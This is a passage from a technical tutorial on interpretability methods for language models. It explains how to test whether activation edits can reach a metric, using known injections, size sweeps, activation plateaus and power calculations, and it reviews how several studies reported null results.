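For GPT-2's layer 8 MLP, the 46.7% from the subspace patch shows that some edit to the activations can affect the metric, so a missing path can't explain why patching the whole activation failed to favour the wrong name. The −8% from patching the whole activation is the number to use for judging whether the model's own variation at the site affects the metric, because that patch changes the activations as they naturally change between the two sentences.

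## Injecting a perturbation whose effect is known

Patching the whole state shows whether the model's own variation at a site moves the metric. But except at a complete cut, the researcher doesn't know what the result should be, and can mistake a bug for a finding. A more general test is to inject a change whose effect the researcher can calculate beforehand, run the model, and compare the calculated effect with the measured one. The easiest place to start is just before the logits, where only a few operations remain. The researcher then moves the injection back towards the site in stages, until the two values stop matching or the injection reaches the site.

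Checking that the output matches a predicted number is a stricter test than checking that it changes, because code that edits the wrong coordinate or applies the edit twice usually changes the output too.

### The first injection

In the earlier example, the final state is (2, 2, 0, 0), and the logit is its first coordinate after root-mean-square scaling, $2/\sqrt{2} = 1.414$. If we add 1 to the state's first coordinate, three ways of predicting the change in the logit give different answers.

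| Method | Calculation | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the scaling fixed | $1/\sqrt{2}$ | +0.707 |
| Gradient | $1/s - h_1^2/(4s^3)$, with $h_1 = 2$ and $s = \sqrt{2}$ | +0.354 |
| Exact | $3/\sqrt{3.25} - 2/\sqrt{2}$ | +0.250 |

Only the exact figure should match the run. Holding the scaling fixed ignores that a larger first coordinate also increases the number the state is divided by. The gradient estimate includes this effect but uses the slope at the starting point for the whole edit. The logit can never exceed 2 here, so no addition to the first coordinate can raise it by more than 0.586.

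A much smaller injection separates these two mistakes. Adding 0.01 changes the logit by 0.00352. The gradient predicts 0.00354, which is close enough, but the prediction with the scaling held fixed is still twice the actual change.

When the measured change is wrong, its value often identifies the bug.

| Measured change after adding 1 | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 0 | The code edited a copy, or the metric reads another position |
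| +1.000 | The code added the 1 after the scaling |
| +0.707 | The code froze the scaling at its original value |
| +0.375 | The edit ran twice |
| −0.305 | The edit went to the second coordinate |
| −0.081 | The edit went to the third or fourth coordinate |
| −0.520 | The code subtracted instead of adding |

A change of +0.354 would suggest that the program reported a gradient estimate and never ran the edit.

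In a real model, the researcher can predict every logit by saving the final residual stream at the measured position, adding the injection, and applying the model's own normalisation and output matrix in float32. The logits the model produces with the injection should match these predictions to within rounding error, which can be large. For logits around 20, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so an injection that should move them by 0.25 is too small for a useful test.

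### Moving the injection back

The fault lies between the last injection that matched its prediction and the first that didn't. A reasonable sequence has four further stages.

1. **The last MLP's output, at the measured position.** In most models this goes straight into the residual stream, so the injection has the same effect as before and the exact prediction still holds. A mismatch means that the code edits the wrong tensor, or that the model normalises the MLP's output before adding it.
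2. **Every position in an earlier layer.** Here the injection is the difference between the states on two inputs. This is the complete-cut test described earlier, so the metric should change by exactly $T$.
3. **The site itself, with a tiny step along the gradient.** A step of length $r$ should change the metric by about $r\,\|\nabla m\|$. If the previous stage worked at the site's own layer and this one fails, the likely causes are a gradient taken at a different tensor, a gap in the recorded calculation, or rounding.
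4. **The site itself, at the size of the planned edit.** There is usually no exact prediction here. If the tiny step worked, a shortfall at this stage points to a nonlinear response and not to a bug.

A weight edit can deliver a known injection too. To add a vector $v$ to a matrix's output on the input $x$, use

$$D = \frac{v\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2},$$

since $Dx = v$. For $x = (1, 2)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the top row of $D$ is (0.2, 0.4) and the bottom row is zero. The same weights act at every token position, and on another input $y$ the edit adds $v$ multiplied by $(x \cdot y)/\|x\|^2$. For $y = (1, 1)$ that factor is 0.6. A prediction that counts only the position the researcher had in mind will therefore be wrong whenever other positions also influence the metric.

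*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses a short version of this sequence. One of its experiments perturbs an activation in one protein language model, carries the perturbation into a second model through a fitted map, and correlates the changes in the two models' outputs. The first control maps a model to itself, so it can fail only if the code is broken. The second maps between adjacent layers of one model, where there is a real correspondence that a working test should detect. Both controls gave correlations of about 1.00 in all three configurations. Shuffling the pairing of perturbations reduced the correlation to −0.16.

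### Choosing the direction, the size and the inputs

A perturbation along the gradient has the largest first-order effect for its length, so it is the best choice for a tiny step. However, the gradient is computed for one input and describes the output only very close to the current activation.

Near the output, a simpler perturbation to inject is a row of the output matrix. Adding the "Paris" row minus the "Rome" row to the activations raises the logit of "Paris" relative to that of "Rome". The effect of adding the same vector in an earlier layer is not known in advance, because the layers in between may respond to that direction in other ways.

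A known feature, such as a steering vector that reliably changes the language of the output, works as the perturbation in earlier layers and at realistic sizes. The prediction, based on previous experiments, is then only the direction in which the output should change.

Random vectors provide a baseline, and their effect is also predictable. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so it typically has about 1/64 of the effect of a gradient injection of the same length. A null result from a handful of random vectors is therefore weak evidence that the site doesn't affect the output. The spread of the effects is more informative than their average, which should be near zero anyway. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes the same idea in privacy audits, which add random Gaussian vectors to a model's training. The expected dot product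 between the model's output and a Gaussian vector left out of training is exactly zero, so the auditor knows the baseline without a second training run.

Random vectors of equal size can also show whether an effect is specific to the chosen direction. *Prune to Probe* (2026) zeroes selected MLP units to help decide when a reasoning model can stop. It discards any state in which ablating random units also moves the stopping score substantially, even if ablating the selected units moves it far more. This rule makes sense for claims about particular units, but in a reach check, a large effect from random edits is useful because it shows that edits at that site can change the metric.

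The injection should be no easier to detect than the effect the researcher wants to rule out, because a test that detects a change of 5 logits may still miss changes of 0.1. If the smallest effect that would matter is $\varepsilon$, an injection of length $\varepsilon/\|\nabla m\|$ along the gradient changes the measured output $m$ by roughly $\varepsilon$.

The researcher should also record the size of the perturbation actually applied. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used this size to predict how far perturbations in different layers would move a model's output probabilities. Size alone predicted a good part of the variation, with held-out scores of 0.514 and 0.394. Adding how much the perturbation had grown or shrunk by the final normalisation raised the scores to 0.543 and 0.457. So injections of equal size are stronger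 tests at some depths than at others.

Even a large set of inputs can't be used to measure an injection's effect on the prediction of a token that never occurs in it. The sparse-autoencoder experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* selected 600 latents, each associated with a particular next token, to test on separate text, but 191 of them could not be tested because their tokens were too rare there. Of these, 118 shared a single token, the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in one article in the selection text and never in the test text.

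### Recovery rates, and a control that failed

A recovery rate is the share of known injections that a test detects. It matters most when a researcher has many null results, because it helps estimate how many of them might be real effects that the test missed.

The same experiment involved training sparse autoencoders on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Each latent's contribution was then subtracted from the residual stream. A latent counted as supported if this increased the loss significantly more on its associated token than elsewhere.

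The test gave evidence of a specific effect for 45% of the 405 latents that had suitable controls, compared with 0.5% of the controls, which were latents of similar activity associated with other tokens. The null results for the other 55% could mean either that these latents have no specific effect on their tokens or that the test missed it.

The experiment ran the same test on directions that should affect the model's predictions. For each token, it ablated the direction of the gradient of the token's logit with respect to the residual stream. "Wrong sign" in the table means the ablation damaged predictions of the token less than predictions elsewhere.

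| Model and layer | Gradient directions | Detected | Wrong sign | Latents supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 94 | 79% | 0% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 110 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 55% | 19% | 58% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 7% | 93% | 42% |

The paper accepts the control only where fewer than 10% of directions had the wrong sign. Pythia-160M alone met this condition, and there the test detected 90% of the directions and supported 40% of the latents. It is therefore unlikely that the test supported so few latents mainly because it misses effects as large as those of the gradient directions. But the 90% is probably too high, because the paper uses the same score to decide which models to keep and to measure detection. Over all four rows, the test detected about 61% of the directions.

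In Pythia-410M the control failed, but the test was not blind. At layer 8 it detected only 7% of the gradient directions and yet supported 42% of the latents. The trouble was more likely in the injection. Ablating a direction $u$ of length 1 changes the activation $a$ by $-(u \cdot a)\,u$. If $u$ points along the gradient, the logit changes by

$$-(u \cdot a)\,\|\nabla m\|$$

to first order. If the activation happens to have a component of −2 along $u$, ablation *raises* the logit. Adding a fixed step along $u$ would avoid this, because it raises the logit to first order whatever the activation was. This may not be the whole explanation, since a direction estimated from many positions can also be wrong for each of them. Either way, a gradient direction has a known effect only if the edit along it has a known sign.

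The experiment also tried the opposite of ablation, switching on each latent at positions where it is normally inactive to see whether this helped the model predict the associated token. It helped for 65% of the 405 latents, including 100 of the 222 for which ablation gave a null result. So for nearly half of the apparent failures, a different edit along the same direction moved the metric as predicted. These figures deserve less weight than the ablation results because the activation test was not part of the original plan and had no matched controls, and some directions might help a token for reasons unrelated to the latent.

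### Small injections on an activation plateau

An injection of realistic size can also have almost no effect on the output because the network is unusually insensitive to small perturbations around its natural activations. Such a region of low sensitivity is called an activation plateau.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mapped these regions by moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. They replaced the residual stream after the first layer, at the last position, with

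$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final layer's output moved. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the output barely moved at first, jumped, and then barely moved again. For two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a roughly even rate.

The jumps were sharper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and became sharper during training. Models with random weights hardly showed them. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in most of the model families they tried but not in Gemma, though a 2026 study discussed below found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B. Hundreds or thousands of gated units changed sign along the path between two prompts that seemed to be separated by a single jump, so the number of units an injection switches is a poor predictor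 of whether the output will change.

The size an injection needs can depend on its direction and on the prompt. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) perturbed GPT-2 Small activations with a typical length of 56 in 100 steps of 0.5. When they moved towards another natural activation, the output changed fastest after about 41 steps on average, at a distance of 21, or 37% of the activation's length. Towards random points with the same mean and covariance as natural activations, it took about 52 steps, or 47%. The standard deviation was about 10 steps in both cases, so a size that works on one prompt may be too small on the next. Plateaus, the regions around an activation where perturbations change the output little, were also weaker around artificial activations than around natural ones. An injection on top of an existing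 edit may therefore have more effect than the same injection into an unedited run.

Plateaus give a practical reason to start near the output. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that in GPT-2 Large, the flat stretches became flatter and the jumps sharper as more layers separated the injection from the measurement. An injection that works in a late layer can therefore fade when the researcher moves it back ten layers, even if the code has no bug. They traced the effect to the MLPs. Holding the MLP outputs constant along the path removed the plateaus, whereas holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The MLPs' Jacobians were also largest at the jumps. A gradient taken at the centre of a plateau can thus be accurate for a tiny step but greatly underestimate the effect of a step that crosses the edge, which is the opposite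 of the error that saturation usually causes.

### Measuring where a plateau ends

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turned the width of a plateau into a number. They rotate the activation $a$ towards a direction $d$ by an angle $\alpha$, which keeps its length constant:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\|a\|\,\frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|},$$

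where $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ at right angles to $a$. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the change in a late layer exceeds a threshold $T$. For two directions compared with each other, $T$ is half of the smaller of their two maximum responses, using medians over 30 short texts.

Most of their experiments used layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B. They asked whether the model responds more readily to single candidate features than to mixtures of two, and summarised the answer in an exponent $p$. At $p = 2$, mixing makes no difference. Above 2, a mixture needs a larger rotation than either direction alone. If the two directions are equally sensitive, an equal mixture has to satisfy

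$$\sin\alpha_{\text{mix}} = 2^{1/2 - 1/p}\,\sin\alpha_{\text{single}}.$$

The last column of the table gives the increase that this formula implies.

| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | Extra rotation for a mixture (in $\sin\alpha$) |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 4.3% |
| Directions optimised to change later layers (MELBO) | 2.21 | 3.3% |
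| Average difference between random prompts | 2.05 | 0.8% |
| Main directions of variation (PCA) | 2.03 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 0.5% |

The result for contrasting prompts also held in five other models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret it as evidence that models suppress noise while staying responsive to their features. They acknowledge that plateaus might instead come from general robustness acquired in training, or from a tendency to push unusual activations back towards natural ones, but a reach check doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

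The exponent matters much less for choosing an injection than the difference in sensitivity between directions. Mixing two features reduces the effect by a few percent, but when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the response by the divergence between output probabilities, the most responsive direction was up to about 70 times as responsive as the least. They had to abandon a single threshold for all directions because some never reached it and others crossed it almost immediately. A known feature also doesn't always beat the random baseline. At some angles, the two features they plotted did so on only about 63% of the texts.

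A threshold of half the maximum response suits comparisons between directions, but it is too large a change to require in most reach checks. A researcher can instead set $T$ to the smallest change in the metric that would matter and report the angle at which a known feature first exceeds it. A planned edit that rotates the activation by much less than this angle was probably too small to change the metric by $T$.

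Adding a vector of length $r$ perpendicular to the activation $a$ turns it by $\arctan(r/\|a\|)$, so rotations and added vectors can be compared by angle. A perpendicular vector half as long as the activation turns it by about 27 degrees, and one of equal length turns it by 45 degrees.

### Large injections and the natural range

Increasing the size of an injection moves the activation off the plateau, but it can also produce an activation that no input would. The injection may then affect the output through units that are normally inactive, as in the hidden-pathway example above.

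*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to see where an injection has moved an activation. They rotate an activation through a full circle, pass every point on the circle through a few layers, and measure how much the output changes per degree. Stretches where the output changes little are basins, in which the layers draw nearby activations together. Natural activations sit in such basins. A path between two natural activations usually crosses a barrier, a stretch where the output changes quickly. These barriers were mostly absent between artificial activations with the same statistics.

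An easier test is to compare the activation's length before and after a block of layers. Natural activations usually grow a little, while artificial ones often shrink. At the best layer in each of three models, a cutoff on this growth almost perfectly separated natural activations from artificial ones with the same mean and covariance (the area under the ROC curve was between 0.965 and 0.997, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). A researcher could measure this growth for injected activations and treat values outside the natural range as a warning. After several more layers, the artificial activations grew at nearly the natural rate, so it is best to measure soon after the injection.

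Finlayson and colleagues also tested whether steering fails when it stops short of a basin or overshoots it. They steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese at layer 16. In one version, they chose the steering strength separately for each token so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. The table shows how often the model's top-ranked token was Chinese after steering.

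| How they chose the strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference between the two averages | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| One strength, tuned on other Wikipedia text | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Bottom of the basin, for each token | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Strength with the fewest non-Chinese outputs, for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Choosing the right size for each input matters, since the last row beats the single tuned strength by 11 points on Wikipedia. Landing at the bottom of the basin recovered only 1 of those 11 points, and 3 of about 8 on other web text. Basins therefore explain some of the failures of a fixed strength, but probably not most.

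### Sweeping the size

Because no single size is safe, the researcher should try a range. The sweep works as follows.

1. Express each size as a fraction of the activation's length. Start near 0.1% and double until the injection is as long as the activation, which takes about eleven sizes.
2. At each size, inject the planned direction, the gradient or a known feature, and at least ten random directions. Run each with both signs.
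3. Record the change in the metric on each input, along with the size of the change that survived rounding.
4. Plot the absolute change against the size, with both axes logarithmic.

On such a plot, a response in proportion to the size is a straight line with a slope of 1. The slope between two sizes $r_1$ and $r_2$ with effects $e_1$ and $e_2$ is

$$\frac{\log(e_2/e_1)}{\log(r_2/r_1)}.$$

If doubling the size multiplies the effect by 16, the slope is 4.

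| Shape of the curve | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Constant at the smallest sizes | Rounding noise |
| Slope of 1 | The gradient predicts the effect well |
| Slope well above 1 over a narrow range | The injection is crossing the edge of a plateau |
| Levels off at large sizes | Saturation |
| Exactly zero, then a jump | A ReLU switched on, a router changed experts, or the top token changed |
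| Exactly zero at every size | No path, or the code didn't write the edit |

For a small change $\delta z$ in the logits, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is approximately half the variance of $\delta z$ over the model's predicted probabilities. If the logits respond linearly, doubling the injection therefore quadruples the divergence, which gives a slope of 2 on log-log axes. On linear axes, the curve starts out flat even if there is no plateau. This may be why Giglemiani and colleagues found that the divergence obscured the plateaus, and used the distance between final-layer activations instead.

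Logits from a single forward pass are a better choice than generated text because they are much easier to predict. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) found in *Chaos in reason* that small perturbations of the prompt's embeddings made later text diverge in sudden jumps, so the size of the difference between two long answers depends little on the size of the injection.

The smallest perturbation that produces a measurable effect also depends on the metric. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), models had to say where in a text the experimenters had disturbed their activations. For each model, noise below a certain level had no effect in the experiment, and with enough noise every model reached an accuracy of about 80% or more. Scoring by the single most likely next token would not have shown this threshold, because accuracy by that measure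 stayed well below chance when the noise was weak.

The known injection helps interpret the result of the planned edit. If the metric stays flat for both up to 20% of the activation's length, and beyond that rises only for the known feature, then the planned edit had no effect at sizes where an effect was possible. If the planned edit was tested only up to 10%, a larger edit might have changed the metric, since even the known feature had no effect at that size.

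Averaging the curves over inputs can hide inputs on which no perturbation size has the intended effect. In the steering experiment by Finlayson and colleagues, some tokens, mainly those that complete a partly written word, led to English output at every strength tested. Most other tokens led to Chinese output with the same vector at the same layer.

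## Reading a null result after the checks

Some reach checks take minutes, while others need more computation than the experiment itself. It makes sense to start with the ones that need the least computation and stop at the first failure, because one failed check is enough to make a null result uninformative.

### The order of the checks

| Check | What it takes | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
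| A path leads from the site to the metric | Reading the code | Change the site or the metric, or clear cached values |
| The edit survives rounding | Comparing the stored weights | Make the edit larger, or run both models in float32 |
| The edit changes something on the test inputs | One forward pass per prompt | Change the inputs, or overwrite the activation |
| The largest likely effect is big enough to detect | One backward pass per prompt and some repeated unedited runs | Enlarge the edit, add prompts or use a less noisy metric |
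| A known injection has its predicted effect | One more run per prompt | Move the injection towards the output to find the fault |

If no repair works, the researcher should report that the experiment did not test the question.

When a single edit is ready to run, it's often quicker to run it before doing the reach checks. A clear effect shows that the edit reaches the metric, so the checks are only needed if the result is null.

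Fixing the intervention code can greatly change the results. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* corrected code that had zeroed the wrong slice, and the new effects of individual heads had a correlation of only 0.057 with the old ones. The two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Null results from the faulty code are therefore not evidence about the heads, and the ablations have to be run again. The same paper also considers whether the metric can change enough to show an effect, since a model that already scores at chance can't get much worse.

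If a researcher keeps enlarging an edit, the output will eventually change, but the change may only show that the edit broke the model. For this reason, Eftekharizadeh refused to raise the strength of an edit. A fair compromise is to use the gradient and the known injection on separate prompts to choose the edit's size before looking at what the planned edit does on the test prompts.

Controls need the third check too. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablated sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 9B and counted how often its True/False answers flipped. Removing 16 latents that ranked highly for both a truth probe and the model's gradient flipped 13% of answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly for the probe alone flipped 6%, and removing 16 random latents flipped 1%. The probe-only ablation shifted the probe's reading by 24%, so it clearly changed the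 activations. The random ablation is harder to interpret because the autoencoder has 16,384 latents and few are active at any one token, so ablating 16 at random may often have removed nothing from the activations.

### The smallest effect an experiment can detect

An edit can reach the metric and still have an effect too small to see above the noise. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation, across prompts, of the difference between the edited and unedited runs, and let $N$ be the number of independent prompts. The smallest average effect that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level is about

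$$2.8\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for 80% of estimates to reach it.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $N = 100$, the smallest detectable effect is 0.14. If the gradient and the size of the edit suggest an effect of at most 0.05, the experiment would detect it only about 17% of the time, so we would expect a null result whether or not the effect exists. Detecting an effect of 0.05 reliably would take 784 prompts. If the 100 prompts are variations on 10 templates, the effective $N$ could be close to 10, and the smallest detectable effect would rise to 0.44.

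*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends doing this calculation before the run, using measured variance, and skipping the run if no feasible number of samples would be enough. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), which tried to change how empathetic a model's answers were, two of the null results came from only 15 samples. Those tests could detect only effects of about one point or more, so the paper claims only that there was no large effect. Detecting an effect of a fifth of a point would have taken about 375 samples.

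A power calculation can't replace the reach checks. If rounding erases an edit and the model's output involves no randomness, every difference between the edited and unedited runs is exactly zero. Both $\sigma$ and the smallest detectable effect are then zero, which makes the experiment look perfectly precise. To avoid this, the researcher can estimate $\sigma$ from edits known to work. If the model samples its text, repeated unedited runs also show how much the metric varies by chance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) includes sham runs of this kind, which go through the whole procedure without an intervention.

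Once the results are in, the confidence interval shows which effects the data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports this range and the smallest detectable effect for its null results. For one of them, the smallest detectable effect was 0.144 standard deviations, but the data excluded only effects larger than 0.174 because the estimate was −0.088. For another result, the data excluded only effects larger than 0.427, and the paper calls it inconclusive instead of null.

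A researcher can claim that an edit makes no practical difference only if the whole interval for its effect falls within a margin set in advance, based on how large a difference would matter. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a study of robot control, calls two conditions equivalent only if the 90% interval for their difference lies within 5 percentage points of zero. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond that margin, the paper reports "no difference detected".

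### An invented edit, from start to finish

Suppose a researcher suspects that one MLP unit in layer 20 of a 32-layer language model helps it answer questions about capital cities. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning, with random sampling, and then answers. The metric is the logit of the right city minus the logit of a fixed wrong city, averaged over 100 prompts. The researcher plans to shrink the unit's outgoing weights.

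**Path.** The edited weights act at every token position, including the one where the model answers, and 12 more layers follow. A path exists.

A researcher first multiplies a unit's 4,096 outgoing weights by 0.999, because gradients predict small changes best. The model stores its weights in bfloat16, so when it is saved and reloaded, every one of those weights has been rounded back to its original value. Multiplying by 0.92 instead changes all of them, and the actual edit has almost exactly the intended size and direction.

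**Activity.** The unit is active on only 9 of the 100 prompts, so the researcher replaces all 100 with others on which it is active. The experiment can then support conclusions only about questions that activate the unit.

Pairs of unedited runs on the same prompt differ with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the smallest detectable effect is 0.14. With the reasoning text held fixed, the gradient suggests that the edit's change to the unit's output could move the average by at most about 0.05, so the edit would probably produce a null result whatever the unit does. Setting the weights to zero makes the change 12.5 times as large and raises the limit to about 0.6.

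For the known injection, the researcher restores the weights, then subtracts a vector from them that has the same length as the one zeroing would remove but points along the average gradient. The predicted fall in the metric is 0.6, and the measured fall is 0.55, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.65. The prediction lies inside the interval, so the code works and an edit of this size at this site can move the metric.

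The planned edit, zeroing the weights, lowers the metric by 0.02, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.12. The interval gives a usable bound on the effect. On these prompts, removing what the unit writes lowers the metric by at most about 0.12 on average, while an equally large change to the same weights lowers it by 0.55.

If the injection had lowered the metric by only 0.02, the planned edit's interval could have been just as narrow, but it would have provided no evidence about the unit.

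Even with this bound, later components may be compensating for the unit, or the edit may be raising the metric on some prompts and lowering it on others. The researcher could check for such opposite effects by having both models answer after the same saved reasoning, which would also remove most of the noise. If $\sigma$ fell to 0.05, the smallest detectable effect would be 0.014. But this test would miss any effect that depends on the edited model writing different reasoning.

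### A failed test as "not established"

Eftekharizadeh studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence in which an expert named a wrong option, and this cue made models choose that option far more often. The model then had to explain its choice. One edit changed the residual stream at the last token of the question by removing a direction that encoded the cue. The main metric was the shift in next-token probabilities just before the explanation, scaled so that 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself.

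For Qwen3-1.7B the effect was 0.0000, with an interval from −0.0029 to 0.0030. Even so, the paper's verdict is only "not established".

Several steps between the edit and the measured output are well supported in this experiment. Eftekharizadeh measured how much each edit changed the activation. The metric was continuous, and the logit differences were in float32, although the weights were in bfloat16. A deliberately large edit also changed the generated text, which shows that the editing code can affect the output.

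It is still unclear whether an edit of the tested size, at the tested site, could move the main metric. The large edit doesn't show this, and the main text doesn't describe an injection with a known effect at the planned size. The paper reports simulated power of 86 to 97%, but the simulation has to assume an effect, so it can't show that the edit can produce one. The information also has another route, because the edit changes only one position and later attention heads can still attend directly to the cue's words in the prompt. "Not established" is therefore the right conclusion, despite the narrow interval.

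A narrow interval is not enough to establish equivalence. In one set of runs with greedy decoding, the effect on the generated explanations was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 cases for Qwen3-1.7B. Eftekharizadeh treats an interval of [0, 0] here as a limit of the metric, not as evidence of equivalence.

### Flat effects with size sweeps and random directions

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from null results. Xun concludes that models come to represent a variable long before their outputs depend on the direction a probe finds for it. The study tested six Pythia models at eight training checkpoints each. From the earliest checkpoint on, probes could read the target variable from the residual stream almost perfectly. Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the residual stream and measured the change in the answer's logit margin. In 43 of the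 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of what random directions of the same length produced at the same site.

Xun argues that the edits were not too weak, because the effect stayed flat at every strength tested. But as in the medical steering experiment, an edit that couldn't affect the output would also produce a flat curve. The paper doesn't list the strengths, so we can't tell whether they were large enough to leave an activation plateau. It mentions "golden-standard" self-checks of its instruments without describing them, and doesn't report any injection with a known effect.

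The random directions give some indirect evidence that the edits can affect the output. Their median effect in the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.033 logits. In that model's 5,120 dimensions, a random direction typically has about 1/72 of the effect of the gradient direction. If the 0.033 is a real response and not rounding noise, a step of length 1 along the gradient should move the margin by roughly 3 logits. The edits would then be easily large enough to affect the output, and the null results would be good evidence that the probe's direction has little more effect than a random one. A single set of runs along the gradient would show whether the margin moves that much.

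The claim that larger models increasingly ignore the direction has weaker support. Xun divides the effect by the typical size of the activation's component along the direction and finds a ratio of about 0.108% for the largest model at the end of training. That component is 2.16, so the effect is about 0.0023 logits, which is roughly 14 times smaller than the median effect of a random direction and too small for the experiment to measure reliably. The component had also grown from 0.038 during training, which would shrink the ratio even if the effect stayed the same. The same step of length 1 therefore went from 26 times the typical component early in training to less than half of it at the end.

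Xun acknowledges that the measurements are noisier in larger models. The paper states that the largest effect anywhere, 0.016, is at or below the noise level in the three largest models. Its own figures show this for only two of them, because the noise level in the 2.8-billion-parameter model is 0.0118. Xun also calls the 43 results "null-equivalent" because they are within two standard deviations of random directions, but this only means that the test did not detect a difference.

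### An experiment that never ran

In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), a preliminary check prevented a null result. Pinto measured how strongly a model needs steering before its behaviour changes, both in ordinary chat and when the model works as an agent with tools. The required strength often differed between the two settings. To find out why, Pinto planned to edit the fixed instructions around the agent's task, keep the task information the same, and see whether the required strength changed. The experiment would have cost about $205.

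Pinto first checked, using only forward passes, whether the planned readout could rank the candidate edits. The readout failed in all six combinations of model family and readout setting, so Pinto did not launch the experiment, even though the budget and statistical power were sufficient. A control edit with no content helped explain the failures by separating cases where the reference reading was poor from cases where an edit had actually removed information.

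The readout was the link that failed here, and the experiment stopped before testing the others. Pinto also withdrew two planned figures, because showing intervals around zero would have made an experiment that never ran look like a measured null result. Part of the experiment could have run on two model families using only one of the readout settings, but Pinto rejected this because it meant choosing the setting after seeing which one passed.

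The earlier links were checked more thoroughly in the steering experiments that did run. Pinto verified in the code that the program recomputed all keys and values at every turn, so stale cached values could not hide an edit. Earlier measurements also showed that the steering direction reached the last layer about as strongly in the agent setting as in chat, with ratios of 0.83 to 1.16.

A separate experiment on reusing cached values ran in full, with 7,400 responses in each of two conditions, but it failed a different check. Both conditions had to cover the same questions, but one covered 199 and the other 200. Pinto therefore reported the experiment's main questions as not scored. This is stricter than most researchers would be, but it avoids presenting a failed comparison as evidence that caching doesn't matter.

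### What to write and what to report

The wording of a null result should depend on which checks were completed. The figures in the table come from the invented example, with a margin of 0.15 fixed in advance.

| Outcome of the checks | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| No path, a lost edit or an inactive site | "We did not test whether the unit matters on these prompts." |
| No evidence that an edit of this size can move the metric | "We have not established an effect of this edit." |
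| Reach confirmed, but a wide interval | "We detected no effect, but would often have missed one smaller than 0.14." |
| Reach confirmed and a narrow interval | "The edit lowers the metric by at most about 0.12, while an equally large edit at the same site lowers it by 0.55." |
| The same, with the 90% interval inside the margin | "The edited and unedited models are equivalent to within 0.15 on this metric." |

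None of these outcomes supports the claim that the unit plays no role in the behaviour, because each covers only one edit, one set of prompts and one metric.

A reader can judge a null result from a short list of facts:

- the site, and the intended and realised size of the edit
- the test inputs, and the share of them on which the site was active
- the metric, its numerical precision, and how many of the measured changes were exactly zero
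- the predicted and measured effects of a known injection at the same site
- the number of independent prompts, the smallest detectable effect and the confidence interval
- any check the researcher skipped, and any change to the edit, inputs or metric after seeing results

A paper with hundreds of null results can report a recovery rate, like the one in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, instead of the separate injection results.
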